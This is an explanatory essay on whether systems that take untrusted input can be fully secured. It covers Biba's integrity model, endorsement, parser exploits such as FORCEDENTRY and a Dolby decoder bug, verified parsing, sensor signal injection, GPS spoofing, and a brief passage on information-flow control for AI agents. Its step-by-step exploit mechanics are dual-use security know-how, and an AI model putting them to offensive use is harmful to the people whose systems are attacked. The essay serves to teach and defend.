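# Whether systems that must deal with an untrusted world can be fully secured

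## The argument that a useful system always stays open to attack

Computer security means keeping a computer system doing what its owner wants while other people try to make it do something else. In practice, this is mostly finding and fixing mistakes in programs before somebody exploits them. The pessimistic view is that this work can never be finished, because a useful system has to take in measurements, messages, orders and new versions of its own software, and each of these gives outsiders some influence over it. On this view, the system stays open to attack even when its defenders are as capable as its attackers.

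Part of this argument is close to a theorem. Another part is a claim about code quality, which the theorem does not cover, and the two are easy to conflate.

### A controller for a water tank

A small networked computer might control the inlet valve of a town's water tank. It would read a level sensor, take commands from an operator over the network and install updates that the manufacturer publishes.

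A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can send something in or read something out. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also includes points where an attacker can cause an effect. For the tank, these points are the network port, the sensor cable, the update channel and the outgoing status messages.

Somewhere inside the controller, bytes from the network are converted into a number that the valve code acts on. This is a trust boundary, where data from an untrusted source enters a part of the system that must behave correctly. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a line through a program that validation code is meant to let data cross safely.

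The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Calling a component "trusted" means that the claim relies on it, whether or not it deserves that trust. The official definition, NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, includes hardware and firmware as well as software. If the claim rests on a mathematical proof, the base also includes the compiler that translated the program and the software that checked the proof.

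A proof needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system may and may not do. CyBOK's *Formal Methods for Security*, a survey chapter in a reference work on the field, calls for a description of the system, the hostile environment it runs in, and the properties it should have. For the tank, one property might be that the valve is shut whenever the level reading is above 90 percent. Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a model of the system meets the specification, though NIST's *formal verification* entry is looser and requires only mathematical reasoning. Unlike testing, which tries some inputs, a proof can cover all of them.

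The property just given is about the sensor's reading, but the town cares about the actual water level. Applying the property to the water means assuming that the sensor gives the true level, which work on the code can't establish. Verification researchers call this an environmental assumption, meaning something the proof takes for granted about the hardware, the surroundings or the attacker's powers.

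### The premises

The argument assumes that a system needs outside input to be useful. This is true of systems that must respond to circumstances nobody knew when they were built, which covers most of what people want computers for. But a program that computes digits of pi needs no input once it is running, and a simple timer could fill some tanks well enough.

The next premise is that input changes behaviour. This is hard to dispute, since a controller that did the same thing whatever the sensor reading would not need the sensor.

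The last premise, that an attacker can supply some of the input, is the one a defender can work on. A locked building protects the sensor cable. Digital signatures let the controller reject orders that don't come from the operator. But the controller has to read a forged order before it can reject it, so the code that checks signatures still handles an attacker's bytes. And a valid signature shows which key signed the order, but not whether a thief was holding the key or somebody had fooled the operator.

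If all three premises are true, a hostile outsider can influence what the controller does. But the outsider can use that influence to cause harm only if some input can make the controller behave unacceptably.

### Three different conclusions

People draw at least three conclusions from these premises:

1. Some entry points always remain.
2. Those entry points always contain exploitable flaws.
3. Code without any flaw can still be steered by false content.

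The claim that a useful system always has entry points is about the meaning of "useful", so it needs to be supported by an argument like the one above. A counterexample would be a system that responds to the world without taking any input from it.

The claim that flaws are always there is much stronger. A flaw here is a mistake that lets crafted input push a program out of its intended states, after which the attacker may be able to run it as an unintended computer, or "weird machine". Establishing that every entry point has a flaw would require either a theorem about all programs that read input or a record of failures so uniform that exceptions look impossible, and a single flawless entry point would refute the claim. The weaker claim that large systems always have flaws in practice is statistical, and counts of discovered defects can help test it.

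A single example is enough to show that false content can cause a bad outcome even when the code meets its specification exactly. If somebody clips a device to the tank's sensor cable that always sends a reading of 40 percent, the controller correctly keeps the valve open and the tank overflows. How often such attacks are possible, and how much damage they do, has to be assessed for each system.

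### Biba's rule, and why a useful system breaks it

The formal version of the argument comes from Kenneth Biba's work for the US Air Force. Military security models of the time kept secret information from flowing down to people without clearance. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) reverses the scheme to keep unreliable information from flowing up.

Every running program (a subject, $s$) and every piece of stored data (an object, $o$) has an integrity level, written $il$. Under the strict policy, a subject may observe an object only if the object is at least as trustworthy as the subject ($il(s) \le il(o)$), and may modify it only if the object is no more trustworthy than the subject ($il(o) \le il(s)$). The policy also bars a program from invoking one with a higher level.

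Now suppose information travels along a chain, where each subject $s_i$ observes object $o_i$ and then modifies object $o_{i+1}$. The two rules give, at every step,

$$il(o_{i+1}) \le il(s_i) \le il(o_i)$$

and stringing the steps together gives $il(o_{n+1}) \le il(o_1)$. The end of the chain is never more trustworthy than its beginning. So nothing of low integrity can influence anything of high integrity, however many intermediaries it passes through.

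In the tank example, the sensor reading has a low integrity level because an outsider can tamper with it. The valve command has a high one because a wrong command floods the street. In a useful controller, the reading affects the command, so a chain runs from one to the other. The theorem then requires the command's level to be no higher than the reading's, but it is higher. No controller can therefore satisfy the strict rule while responding to the sensor and keeping the labels accurate.

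There are a few options, and each gives something up. The controller can ignore the sensor. The designer can mark the sensor's reading as trustworthy, but Biba states explicitly that the guarantee is only as good as the assignment of levels. The designer can mark the valve command as low-integrity, but then the command is no longer protected. Or the system can break the rule at a chosen place and under chosen conditions.

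Biba also described two less strict policies. In the "low-water mark" version, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read. The tank controller would lose the right to move the valve after reading its sensor once, and only a restart would restore it. In the "ring" version, a program may read anything and keep its level, but it is responsible for validating what it reads, which is roughly how a working controller has to operate.

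### Endorsement

David Clark and David Wilson built the exception into their model. Their 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, drew on bookkeeping, where clerks enter figures all day and the accounts must still balance. It distinguished constrained data, which the system keeps valid, from unconstrained data, which arrives from outside. Only certified procedures may change constrained data. A procedure that accepts unconstrained data must, for *every possible value* of the input, either make a valid change or make none. For the tank, the procedure must either convert a string of bytes into a permitted target level or reject it, whatever the bytes are.

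This step, generally called endorsement, is where a system decides to treat untrusted data as fit to act on. In *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (2017), Cecchetti, Myers and Arden define it as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. They observe that noninterference, the strict condition that no forbidden flow happens at all, is too restrictive for most real systems, and that a system loses it as soon as it permits any exception such as endorsement.

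Endorsement is also easy to get wrong. For example, a password checker takes a guess from an untrusted user, endorses it, compares it with the stored password and releases the answer. Earlier type systems, which check information flows automatically, accepted this program. But they also accepted faulty or malicious code that passed in the stored password as the guess, which let an attacker who knew nothing log in. The paper fixes this with a rule that nobody may endorse information its supplier could not have seen, and proves that its language enforces the rule. A system can therefore give up the strict rule and still keep some guarantees. But this guarantee concerns only what the supplier could have known, so it still allows the endorsement of a false water level from someone who knows no secrets.

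Designers of AI agents, programs in which a language model reads material and then takes actions, have recently adopted the same methods. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) labels data as trusted or untrusted. *SPA* (2026) applies Biba's rule by name to the tools an agent may call, and *Flowsh* (2026) describes a policy that permits an action only if the model's decision depends solely on trusted inputs. An agent under that policy could not act on an email from a stranger, which is safe but often defeats the purpose of having the agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a small formal language for such agents, therefore includes an "endorse" operation, its only construct that relaxes noninterference for integrity. The paper also offers two restricted versions of the operation but does not formally describe what the restrictions achieve.

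### What the theorem leaves open

Biba's theorem and the premise that a useful system acts on outside input together prove that some entry points remain, because low-integrity data must get through somewhere.

The theorem also supports the claim about false content, though less than it might seem. Biba's report for MITRE lists supplying false data among the threats one subsystem can pose to another, and the strict rule would have blocked false data that the system instead endorsed. But the theorem is about influence, which need not cause harm. If the tank has an overflow pipe that can carry the full inlet flow, a false reading wastes water but doesn't cause a flood.

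Biba's theorem cannot show that a useful system must have exploitable flaws, because it assumes that somebody has already checked that the subsystem behaves properly, and leaves that job to program verification. Clark and Wilson's condition, if anything, suggests that such flaws are avoidable, since it would make little sense to require a procedure that handles every possible input correctly if none could exist.

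Fred Cohen's early work on computer viruses comes closer to a general impossibility result. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether it is a virus. If one existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and infects other programs only if the verdict is "not a virus". This rules out a perfect detector for arbitrary programs, but it does not show that any particular program is flawed, and a designer who can choose which program to write does not need to judge all the others. Cohen (1987) identifies three kinds of system that could be protected from viruses: those with no sharing, those that limit both sharing and how far information can be passed on, and those that do not interpret information in a general way. The tank's sensor input can belong to the last kind because the controller treats it only as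 a number, but the update channel cannot because updates are instructions.

### Can a system be free of flaws?

No theorem settles the question, and opinion is divided. In the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman states the optimistic view that a system designed and operated by an ideal defender would have no vulnerabilities, and even an ideal attacker could not break in. Newman concedes in a footnote that the specification might be wrong, somebody might trick or coerce an authorised user, and information might leak by routes the proof doesn't cover. He is denying that flaws are inevitable, which is compatible with everything above about false content.

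The opposing view is that anyone running a sufficiently large system must assume it has vulnerabilities. The best reason for this view comes from Lohn (2025), who writes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that vulnerabilities are probably not infinite, but people discover them at a rate consistent with an infinite supply. This is strong evidence about the software in use today, but weak evidence about a small program designed to be proved correct. The discovery rate would also look much the same if the supply were finite and programmers kept adding new vulnerabilities. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has claimed that defects are finite.

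In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (April 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier takes a position somewhere in between. He calls vulnerability-free code an impossible goal but allows that very good AI tools could make code *essentially* free of vulnerabilities. For most practical purposes, that differs little from Newman's ideal.

### If both sides are equally capable AI systems

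The supply of flaws matters a great deal once attacker and defender are AI systems of equal skill. Suppose each side, searching independently, finds any given flaw nine times out of ten. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent. With one flaw in the system, that is the attacker's whole chance. With ten it is about 61 percent, and with a hundred it is a near certainty. With none it is zero, however clever the attacker. (The independence assumption matters too. If both sides run the same model and it finds the same flaws each time, the defender who searches first and patches in time leaves nothing behind that the attacker would find.)

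Attackers and defenders can be equally skilled without being evenly matched. Lohn expects that AI would probably help attackers more if it made undiscovered vulnerabilities plentiful, but that superhuman AI might shift the advantage back to defenders if it could produce provably secure software. He adds that this balance matters beyond any single system because, in the theory of international conflict, technology that helps defence more than offence gives each side less reason to strike.

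None of this stops false content. Schneier expects attackers who run out of software flaws to go after users, unintended loopholes and the defending AI systems. If an attacker's AI fabricates level readings for the tank and a defender's AI tries to spot them, having proved the defender's code correct does not help. Information the attacker cannot forge would help, such as readings from a second sensor on a cable he cannot reach.

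## Reading input: how a parser can be taken over, and what a verified parser prevents

Before the tank controller can check a command, it must convert a string of bytes into a target level. Code that does this kind of conversion is called a parser. Attackers target parsers because almost any system that accepts messages has one, and it usually runs before the system has checked whether a message makes sense.

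*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) traces how attackers learned to take over parsers. In a well-known tutorial from the 1990s, the attacker sends more data than the program has set aside room for. The excess overwrites the address where the program will continue, replacing it with the address of instructions included in the message. A year later, a hacker called Solar Designer showed that the attacker doesn't need to send any instructions, because the program's memory already contains plenty of useful code. By 2000, people were chaining fragments of this code into longer sequences. On this account, an exploit is a program written in crafted input, and the fragments it runs on form the "weird machine" mentioned earlier.

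### Sane states and weird states

The security researcher Thomas Dullien made this precise in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. The programmer starts with an intended finite-state machine, a set of states and rules for how each input moves the machine between them. Nobody sells a processor that is exactly that machine, so the programmer writes a program that emulates it on a general-purpose processor. A bug is a departure from what the correct program would have done, so defining a bug requires the intended machine.

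The processor's memory can hold far more patterns than the intended machine has states. Dullien sorts them into three groups:

- A *sane* state represents some state of the intended machine.
- A *transitory* state occurs partway through an intended step, and always leads to a sane state whatever input comes next.
- A *weird* state is anything else.

If the tank controller's intended machine has one state for each whole-number target from 0 to 100, the controller is in a weird state when the memory cell for the target holds 7,000. Programming mistakes are probably the most common cause of weird states, but faulty hardware or a damaged copy of the program can also cause them.

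A program in a weird state usually keeps running, applying its ordinary steps to memory contents that are no longer what those steps were written to handle. The program's owner sees incoming messages as data, but it is always equally correct to see them as the sender can, as instructions that change the memory in ways the code determines. This is harmless as long as every instruction leads from one sane state to another. In a weird state, the instructions have effects that nobody planned, and an attacker who works out those effects can use them to write a program.

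Dullien defines exploitation as getting a program into a suitable sane state, pushing it into a weird state, and then sending inputs until it violates a security property.

### A server that keeps secrets

Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs, each made up of a password and a secret. Passwords and secrets are all nonzero 32-bit numbers. If a user sends a new password with a secret, the server stores the pair. If a user sends a password that is already stored, the server prints the matching secret and deletes the pair.

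The security property is that nobody gets a secret except by knowing or guessing its password. Dullien states this as a game. The attacker prepares a strategy, which may be randomised. The defender picks a password and a secret at random. The attacker exchanges $n_{setup}$ messages with the server, the defender stores the pair, and the attacker exchanges another $n_{exploit}$ messages. The server is secure if

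$$P[\text{the server prints the defender's secret}] \le \frac{n_{setup}+n_{exploit}}{2^{32}}$$

An attacker who sends a million messages should succeed at most about once in 4,300 games.

Dullien then lets the attacker stop the server once per game, at any moment, and flip any one bit in memory outside seven protected cells. Whether this breaks the server depends on how the programmer stored the pairs.

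One version uses linked lists. Each record takes up three cells, for the password, the secret and the address of the next record. The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker stores three pairs in cells 0 to 8, and the defender's pair goes into the record at cells 9 to 11.
2. The attacker withdraws two of his pairs and stores two new ones, so that one of his records points to another that starts at cell 6.
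3. He flips one bit of that pointer, which changes it from 6 to 7. The server now reads the record one cell out of step. It takes the attacker's secret for a password, the pointer after it for a secret, and the defender's password for a pointer.
4. He sends his own secret as a password. It matches, so the server prints the "secret" and frees the record. Freeing a record means writing the address of the next free slot, 12, into its last cell, and that cell holds the defender's password.
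5. The defender's password is now 12. The attacker sends 12 and receives the secret.

The attack takes nine messages and works practically every time, although the bound allows a success rate of only about two in a billion for that many messages.

The other version keeps passwords and secrets side by side in a flat array and searches it from the start for every message. A flipped bit can change a password or a secret, set either to zero, or give two entries the same password. Dullien shows that none of these changes helps an attacker much. An attacker who knows an entry's password could already change the entry through normal use, by withdrawing the pair and storing a different one. An attacker who doesn't know the password has only replaced one unknown number with another. A duplicate password or a zero secret puts the server in a weird state, but an attacker could get the same behavior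 from the server without flipping a bit.

Reproducing a flip honestly can mean filling up to 4,999 slots with dummy pairs and emptying them again, so the flip is worth at most 10,000 extra messages. That is about one chance in 430,000. (The proof rests on two lemmas that Dullien leaves readers to check against the code, and it covers a single flipped bit, not an attacker who can rewrite memory freely.)

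The flat array is slower, but it contains no pointers, so the attacker has no stored address to alter. Dullien concludes that complexity in the target favours the attacker, and that most programs can be exploited once corrupted. He also notes that the linked-list attack never diverts the server from its normal sequence of instructions. Defences that only guard against such diversions would not have detected it.

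The bit flip is a gift, though. A real attacker usually has to find a mistake in the code that does something similar.

### An image that contained a computer

Attackers do find such mistakes. In 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates spyware, captured an exploit that someone had used against a Saudi activist. The exploit, called FORCEDENTRY, needed no click from the victim. It came from NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells the phone spyware Pegasus to governments. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, analyzed it.

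Apple wanted animated GIF images in its iMessage app to loop forever, so the phone processed every incoming file whose name ended in ".gif" before displaying the message. But the image library ignored file names and worked out the format from the contents. Anyone who knew a user's phone number could therefore send data to more than 20 image decoders on that phone, probably hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

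The attackers sent a PDF containing an image in JBIG2, a compression format from the 1990s for scanned documents. The decoder kept its total count of symbols in a 32-bit number. The crafted file made the total too large to fit, so it wrapped round to a small value, and the decoder reserved too little memory. The decoder then wrote past the end of that memory and corrupted its record of the page's size. Drawing commands could then reach memory outside the page.

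JBIG2 has no scripting language, but it has commands that combine pixels with logical operations such as AND and XOR, which are enough to build any digital circuit. The file contained more than 70,000 commands that together formed a small computer with registers and a 64-bit adder. The attackers used this computer to search the phone's memory and prepare the next stage of the attack. Few real cases match Dullien's description of input as instructions so literally.

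Attackers don't usually need to build a computer out of image features. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) describes a later NSO attack that also exploited an image decoder. The analyst expected to find another such computer, but the attack didn't use one.

### Phones that decode messages before anyone opens them

Attacks of this kind have continued. An iMessage exploit put Pegasus spyware on a Serbian student movement member's iPhone in December 2025 and January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone* (2026).

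A convenience feature can expose an old parser, as a demonstration on Android shows. To transcribe voice messages, Google's messaging app decodes incoming audio before the user opens anything. Google Project Zero (2026) found that this let attackers reach a Dolby audio decoder on most Android phones. One field in the Dolby format gives the length of a block of extra data. The published specification sets no limit on that length, although a frame of audio has room for only about three kilobytes of such data. When the decoder rounded a huge length up to a multiple of eight, the number wrapped round to a small one, so the decoder reserved too little memory, as in FORCEDENTRY.

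The researchers combined this flaw with a second one in a hardware driver and got complete control of a Pixel 9. Finding the decoder flaw took less than two days, after about three weeks of preparation, and exploiting it took roughly eight person-weeks (Google Project Zero, 2026). Adapting the decoder exploit to the Pixel 10 was fairly straightforward (Google Project Zero, 2026). The team could not exploit the flaw on iPhones and Macs, because Apple had compiled the decoder with an option that adds automatic checks on memory boundaries.

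This is only partly evidence that a useful phone must be open to attack. A phone has to accept messages from strangers to be much use. But Android phones provide no way to record in the Dolby formats, so a genuine voice message is very unlikely to use them. Google could have left that decoder out of automatic transcription, and hardly anyone would have noticed.

### Treating input as a language

Researchers in the early 2010s argued that failures like these occur because programmers rarely define what counts as valid input. Their approach is called language-theoretic security, or LangSec. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues propose treating the acceptable inputs as a formal language, meaning a precisely defined set of strings. The parser must then recognise that language, which means accepting every string in the set and rejecting all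 others.

For the tank, the language could be the word SET, a space, a whole number from 0 to 100 and a line break. A short pattern describes it completely:

`SET (100|[1-9]?[0-9])\n`

The controller checks the whole message against the pattern before any other code uses it. The LANGSEC slogan for this is "Full Recognition Before Processing". A "shotgun parser" instead scatters checks through the code that processes the message, so the program has already acted on part of the message by the time a check finds that the rest is invalid.

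LangSec researchers also advise designers to keep the input language simple. They measure simplicity with the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by how powerful a machine must be to recognise them. The tank's commands form a *regular* language, which needs only a fixed amount of memory. *Deterministic context-free* languages allow nesting, such as brackets inside brackets, and need a stack. The researchers recommend using nothing more complex than these. Up to that level, an algorithm can decide whether two grammars describe the same language, which matters when two programs have to read a message the same way. At the top of the hierarchy, the input is in effect a program, and no general procedure can decide what an arbitrary program will do.

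Momot, Bratus and colleagues, in *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, list the habits of design that get in the way of safe recognition. These are some of the features involved, with cases from their paper:

| Feature of the format or parser | Why it causes trouble | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Programs inside data | No check can predict in general what they will do | TrueType fonts carry a full programming language, which one attack used to manipulate memory in the operating system's core |
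| Commands that move a write position | Whether a command is valid depends on the commands before it | Adobe Reader failed to check such moves in BMP images, so pixel data could land elsewhere in memory |
| One field with two meanings | A sender can choose the meaning the designer forgot about | In a protocol for setting clocks, the field that named a key could also mean "no authentication required" |
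| Accepting a stated length that disagrees with the content | The program trusts the number instead of the data | In the Heartbleed bug, the encryption library OpenSSL processed requests that were shorter than they claimed |
| Automatic repair of bad input | A checker can't tell harmless damage from an attack | PDF and Flash readers "correct" faulty files, and attackers use the corrections |

Formats also tend to gain features over time. Bratus and colleagues recall an old hoax warning people that just reading a certain email would ruin their computers. Experts rightly laughed at it, because email was plain text at the time. Email programs later began to support web formatting and active content, which made the warning sensible advice.

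LangSec might have prevented many of OpenSSL's vulnerabilities. Momot and colleagues reviewed 47 that were reported between January 2015 and June 2016, and judged that 35 would not have occurred if OpenSSL's designers had avoided the listed habits. Most of the other 12 involved cryptography or concurrency. The researchers applied their own categories with hindsight, so 35 may be too high. Still, it is striking that most of these flaws in a cryptography library had to do with reading messages.

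The theory behind LangSec is less decisive than its proponents suggest. Sassaman and colleagues claim that a system cannot in practice be made secure if its valid inputs cannot be simply parsed, citing results about undecidable problems. But those results concern procedures that must work for every grammar or every program, while a designer needs only one correct parser for one format. Similarly, a designer can still write a program that is easy to judge despite Cohen's result on viruses. The Dolby and JBIG2 flaws were both errors in computing a size, and neither involved an undecidable problem.

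A simple language does not guarantee a correct parser either. Momot and colleagues mention the web server Nginx, whose hand-written parser was a finite automaton, the least powerful kind of machine in the hierarchy. But its code mixed together the states for every part of the grammar, so auditors could not follow it. A length-calculation bug was found in it more than ten years after a very similar one in the rival server Apache was thoroughly understood. A simple format makes it feasible to write a correct parser, and a proof can establish that a given parser is correct.

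### Does any proof of correctness rule out code injection?

Researchers in formal verification argue that proofs are even more useful here than they look, because defenders don't need to list every trick attackers will use, which nobody can do since some haven't been invented yet.

Suppose a program is proven to satisfy its specification on every possible input, and the specification forbids at least one behaviour, called BAD, that the underlying machine could carry out. If some input let an attacker run arbitrary code, the attacker could make the program carry out BAD and violate its specification. That would contradict the proof, so no such input exists, even if the specification never mentions code injection.

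For example, suppose a service adds positive numbers, and its specification requires only that every output be positive. An attacker who could run arbitrary code in the service could make it print zero, which would violate the specification. So if the proof that the service meets its specification is sound, no attacker can run arbitrary code in it.

The logic is valid, and it answers the common worry that a specification would need a clause for each type of attack. But it rules out only *arbitrary* code, not attacks that stay within the behaviour the specification allows, and a weak specification allows a lot. Suppose somebody proved only that Dullien's server never prints anything except zero or a number that a user has stored. This would exclude arbitrary code injection, because it forbids nearly every possible output, but the server could still give the defender's secret to anyone who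 requested it. To protect the secret, the specification has to state who may receive it.

The argument also depends on the real machine behaving like the one in the proof. Dullien's two servers are meant to implement the same intended machine, and a correct implementation of either could pass a proof that assumes memory keeps its contents. Yet one flipped bit ruins the linked-list version and barely affects the flat-array version. A proof can show this difference only if it includes the attacker's power to flip a bit, as Dullien's does.

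Finally, the proof has to cover everything the attacker could corrupt. If a verified parser shares memory with unverified code, a flaw in that code may let an attacker overwrite the parser's data or the parser itself. The unverified code can also mishandle a message that the parser correctly accepted. Sassaman and colleagues acknowledge that a provably correct parser greatly reduces the attack surface but does not make a system unexploitable.

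### EverParse

EverParse, a tool from Microsoft Research and its collaborators, is the best-known attempt to put verified parsers into everyday use. An engineer describes a message format, including constraints such as "this field gives the length of that one", and EverParse generates a parser in the C programming language, along with a proof that a computer checks.

The proof shows that the parser never reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use, that its arithmetic never overflows, and that it accepts exactly the messages that fit the description. The version for operating-system code also never reads the same byte twice. This matters when sender and receiver share memory, because the sender could otherwise change a message after the parser had checked it.

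Microsoft uses EverParse in Hyper-V, the software that lets many customers' virtual machines share one physical computer. A hostile customer can send malformed network messages from inside a virtual machine to the software that controls the computer, so a parser flaw there could expose the other customers on it. Parsers generated by EverParse have replaced handwritten ones for nearly 100 message formats. The generated code stayed within the Hyper-V team's limit of about a 2 percent slowdown.

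EverParse has run inside Windows since about 2021, which is good evidence that verified parsing is practical at scale. This is weaker evidence that EverParse is secure, because outsiders can't know how hard anyone has tried to break it. The proof is a better reason to trust its security, at least against the flaws the proof covers.

A verified parser can prevent flaws like the Dolby one. If the parser had been proved free of integer wraparound and built from a format description that required the block to fit inside its frame, it would have rejected the crafted file. Checking the format first might not have prevented FORCEDENTRY, because the JBIG2 error occurred while the decoder was gathering the symbols it needed to draw the page. Ruling out that error would also have required a proof about the decoder, which is a larger job.

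An engineer can also describe the wrong format, and EverParse will then generate a parser for that format. Even a correct description covers only the form of a message, so a verified parser will accept a false sensor reading that is in the right format.

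## Reading sensors: input that is well formed and false

A verified parser will accept "40" from the tank's level sensor whether the tank is at 40 percent or at 80. A stricter format wouldn't help, because "40" is sometimes the correct reading, and the bytes are the same when it is false. An attacker who can choose the reading can therefore mislead the system without a weird machine.

Well-formed but false input is a problem for many systems, including financial contracts that read manipulated prices and neural networks that misread doctored road signs. Sensors are the simplest case because their readings are supposed to match a physical fact.

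### From water level to number

Software receives only the final output of a measurement. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of weaknesses in sensor hardware, describes the steps that produce it. A transducer converts the physical quantity into a small voltage. An amplifier enlarges the voltage, a filter removes unwanted frequencies, and a digitizer measures the result at regular intervals and outputs numbers. An interface circuit then sends the numbers to the computer.

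Engineers design each part for a particular kind of signal, but the parts also respond to signals outside the intended range and to other kinds of signal. A microphone, for example, can respond to ultrasound and to light.

| Part | What an outsider can send | Effect on the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Transducer | Sound at the natural frequency of a tiny moving part | A motion sensor registers movement that never happened |
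| Amplifier | Radio waves, with the input wires acting as an antenna | A rapid oscillation becomes a steady offset |
| Filter | A very strong signal at a frequency it should block | Some of the signal gets through |
| Digitizer | An oscillation faster than half the sampling rate | The oscillation looks like a slow change |
| Cable and interface | Electrical interference, or substitute messages | The computer receives different numbers |

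If the digitizer takes 1,000 samples a second and the voltage oscillates 10,001 times a second, each sample falls slightly later in the cycle than the one before. The samples trace a smooth wave that repeats once a second, and no one can tell from them that the real oscillation was ten thousand times faster.

Microphones can pick up commands that nobody in the room hears. An ideal microphone's output would be proportional to the sound $x$, but a real one behaves more like $a_1x + a_2x^2$. If the sound consists of two ultrasonic tones, at 40,000 and 41,000 Hz, the squared term multiplies them together, and

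$$2\cos\alpha\cos\beta = \cos(\alpha-\beta) + \cos(\alpha+\beta)$$

so the recording contains a tone at the difference, 1,000 Hz, which is well within the range of speech. Researchers have used this effect to inject whole voice commands. They have also done it with a laser. The flickering light heats the microphone, the heat makes it move, and the movement produces a voltage.

Digital signatures can't prevent any of this, because cryptography can protect the numbers only once they exist. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) says that the conversion from a physical quantity to an electrical one "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". Putting the whole sensor on one chip with a digital output doesn't solve this, since sound has caused false readings in motion sensors built that way. An attacker can also leave the sensor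 alone and change what it measures, for example by holding a flame to a thermometer that is working perfectly.

It is less clear how often anyone does this outside a laboratory. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe an experiment in which weak radio signals made implanted heart devices withhold pacing or deliver shocks, but as of 2019 every openly reported attack of this type had taken place in a lab. Xiao and colleagues cite continuing doubts about how practical such attacks are. *SenTrojan* (2026) points out that they tend to work on one type of sensor and stop when the attacker turns the signal off. It investigates a more lasting method, hiding a change in the sensor's circuit so that a previously resistant sensor responds to a chosen trigger.

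### False positions in the sky

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint signals from several satellites. Jamming drowns out these signals, and flight crews usually notice at once. Spoofing replaces the signals with counterfeits, and the receiver then outputs a false position, sometimes without any warning in the cockpit, according to the *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association.

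Airlines reported 193 percent more spoofing incidents in 2025 than in 2023, and 67 percent more jamming (IATA (2026)). Some of that rise could be because crews got better at recognising and reporting interference. But GPS signal losses also rose in data that aircraft record automatically, from 39.9 per 1,000 flights in 2023 to a provisional 57.1 in 2025. IATA is still developing a comparable measure for spoofing. *Valuing Diffuse Global Public Goods from Satellite Constellations* (2025) cites an estimate by the aviation group OPSGROUP that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day in 2024.

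A false position can set off a false "pull up" alarm, because the terrain warning system is using the wrong location. Receivers often take more than half an hour to recover. Crews cope by cross-checking their position against ground radio beacons, air traffic control and inertial systems, which track the aircraft's own movements. In *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, a presentation for IATA, Careen therefore argues for keeping the beacons until there are robust alternatives. Other instruments do not always prevent an accident. Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) describes a medical evacuation plane that crashed into mountains in New Mexico at night after a military jamming exercise knocked out its GPS.

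In one type of spoofing, called meaconing, the attacker records genuine satellite signals and rebroadcasts them after a delay. A digital signature on the satellite's message would still be valid, because the satellite did send that message. The receiver computes the wrong position because position depends on when the signals arrive and by what route, which the signature does not cover.

Signal strength can sometimes reveal GPS spoofing. Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, so their strengths should depend on each satellite's position and the antenna's orientation. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) proposes looking for signals whose strengths are unnaturally similar, using only measurements that ordinary receivers already make. An attacker with several well-placed transmitters might get past this check, but that attack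 is harder to mount.

### How many corrupted sensors are too many?

Suppose the town installs five level sensors. The tank is at 80 percent, and an attacker who controls two of the sensors makes them read 40. The controller receives 40, 40, 80, 80, 80. If its designer is sure that the attacker controls at most two sensors, the controller can rule out a level of 40, which would require three sensors to be wrong.

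If the tank is at 80 and an attacker controls three of its five sensors, the controller can receive 40, 40, 40, 80, 80. It would receive the same numbers if the tank were at 40 and the attacker controlled the other two sensors. A majority vote gives the wrong answer in the first case, and no rule can give the right answer in both, because the input is identical.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, found the exact limit for a much wider class of systems. Their system has a state $x$, a list of numbers that changes over time by a known linear rule, and $p$ sensors with readings $y$:

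$$x^{(t+1)} = Ax^{(t)}, \qquad y^{(t)} = Cx^{(t)} + e^{(t)}$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes, $C$ describes what each sensor measures, and $e$ is whatever the attacker adds. The attacker may add anything, but only to the same $q$ sensors throughout. A system is observable if its readings over time determine its state. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering the state despite $q$ corrupted sensors: the system must stay observable after removing *any* $2q$ sensors.

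The factor of two arises because there are two cases to tell apart, each with a different group of $q$ corrupted sensors. Suppose that after removing some set of $2q$ sensors, the rest cannot distinguish state $x$ from state $x'$. The removed sensors can be split into two groups of $q$. In the first case, the true state is $x$, and the attacker makes the first group read as it would for $x'$. In the second, the true state is $x'$, and the attacker makes the second group read as it would for $x$. All $p$ sensors give the same readings in both cases, so nobody can tell which state is the true one.

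The converse also holds. If two explanations fit the data and each requires at most $q$ of the $p$ sensors to be wrong, at least $p-2q$ sensors are right in both. If those sensors are enough to determine the state, both explanations must give the same state.

Fawzi and colleagues write the condition as

$$|\mathrm{supp}(Cz) \cup \mathrm{supp}(CAz) \cup \dots \cup \mathrm{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)| > 2q \quad \text{for all } z \neq 0$$

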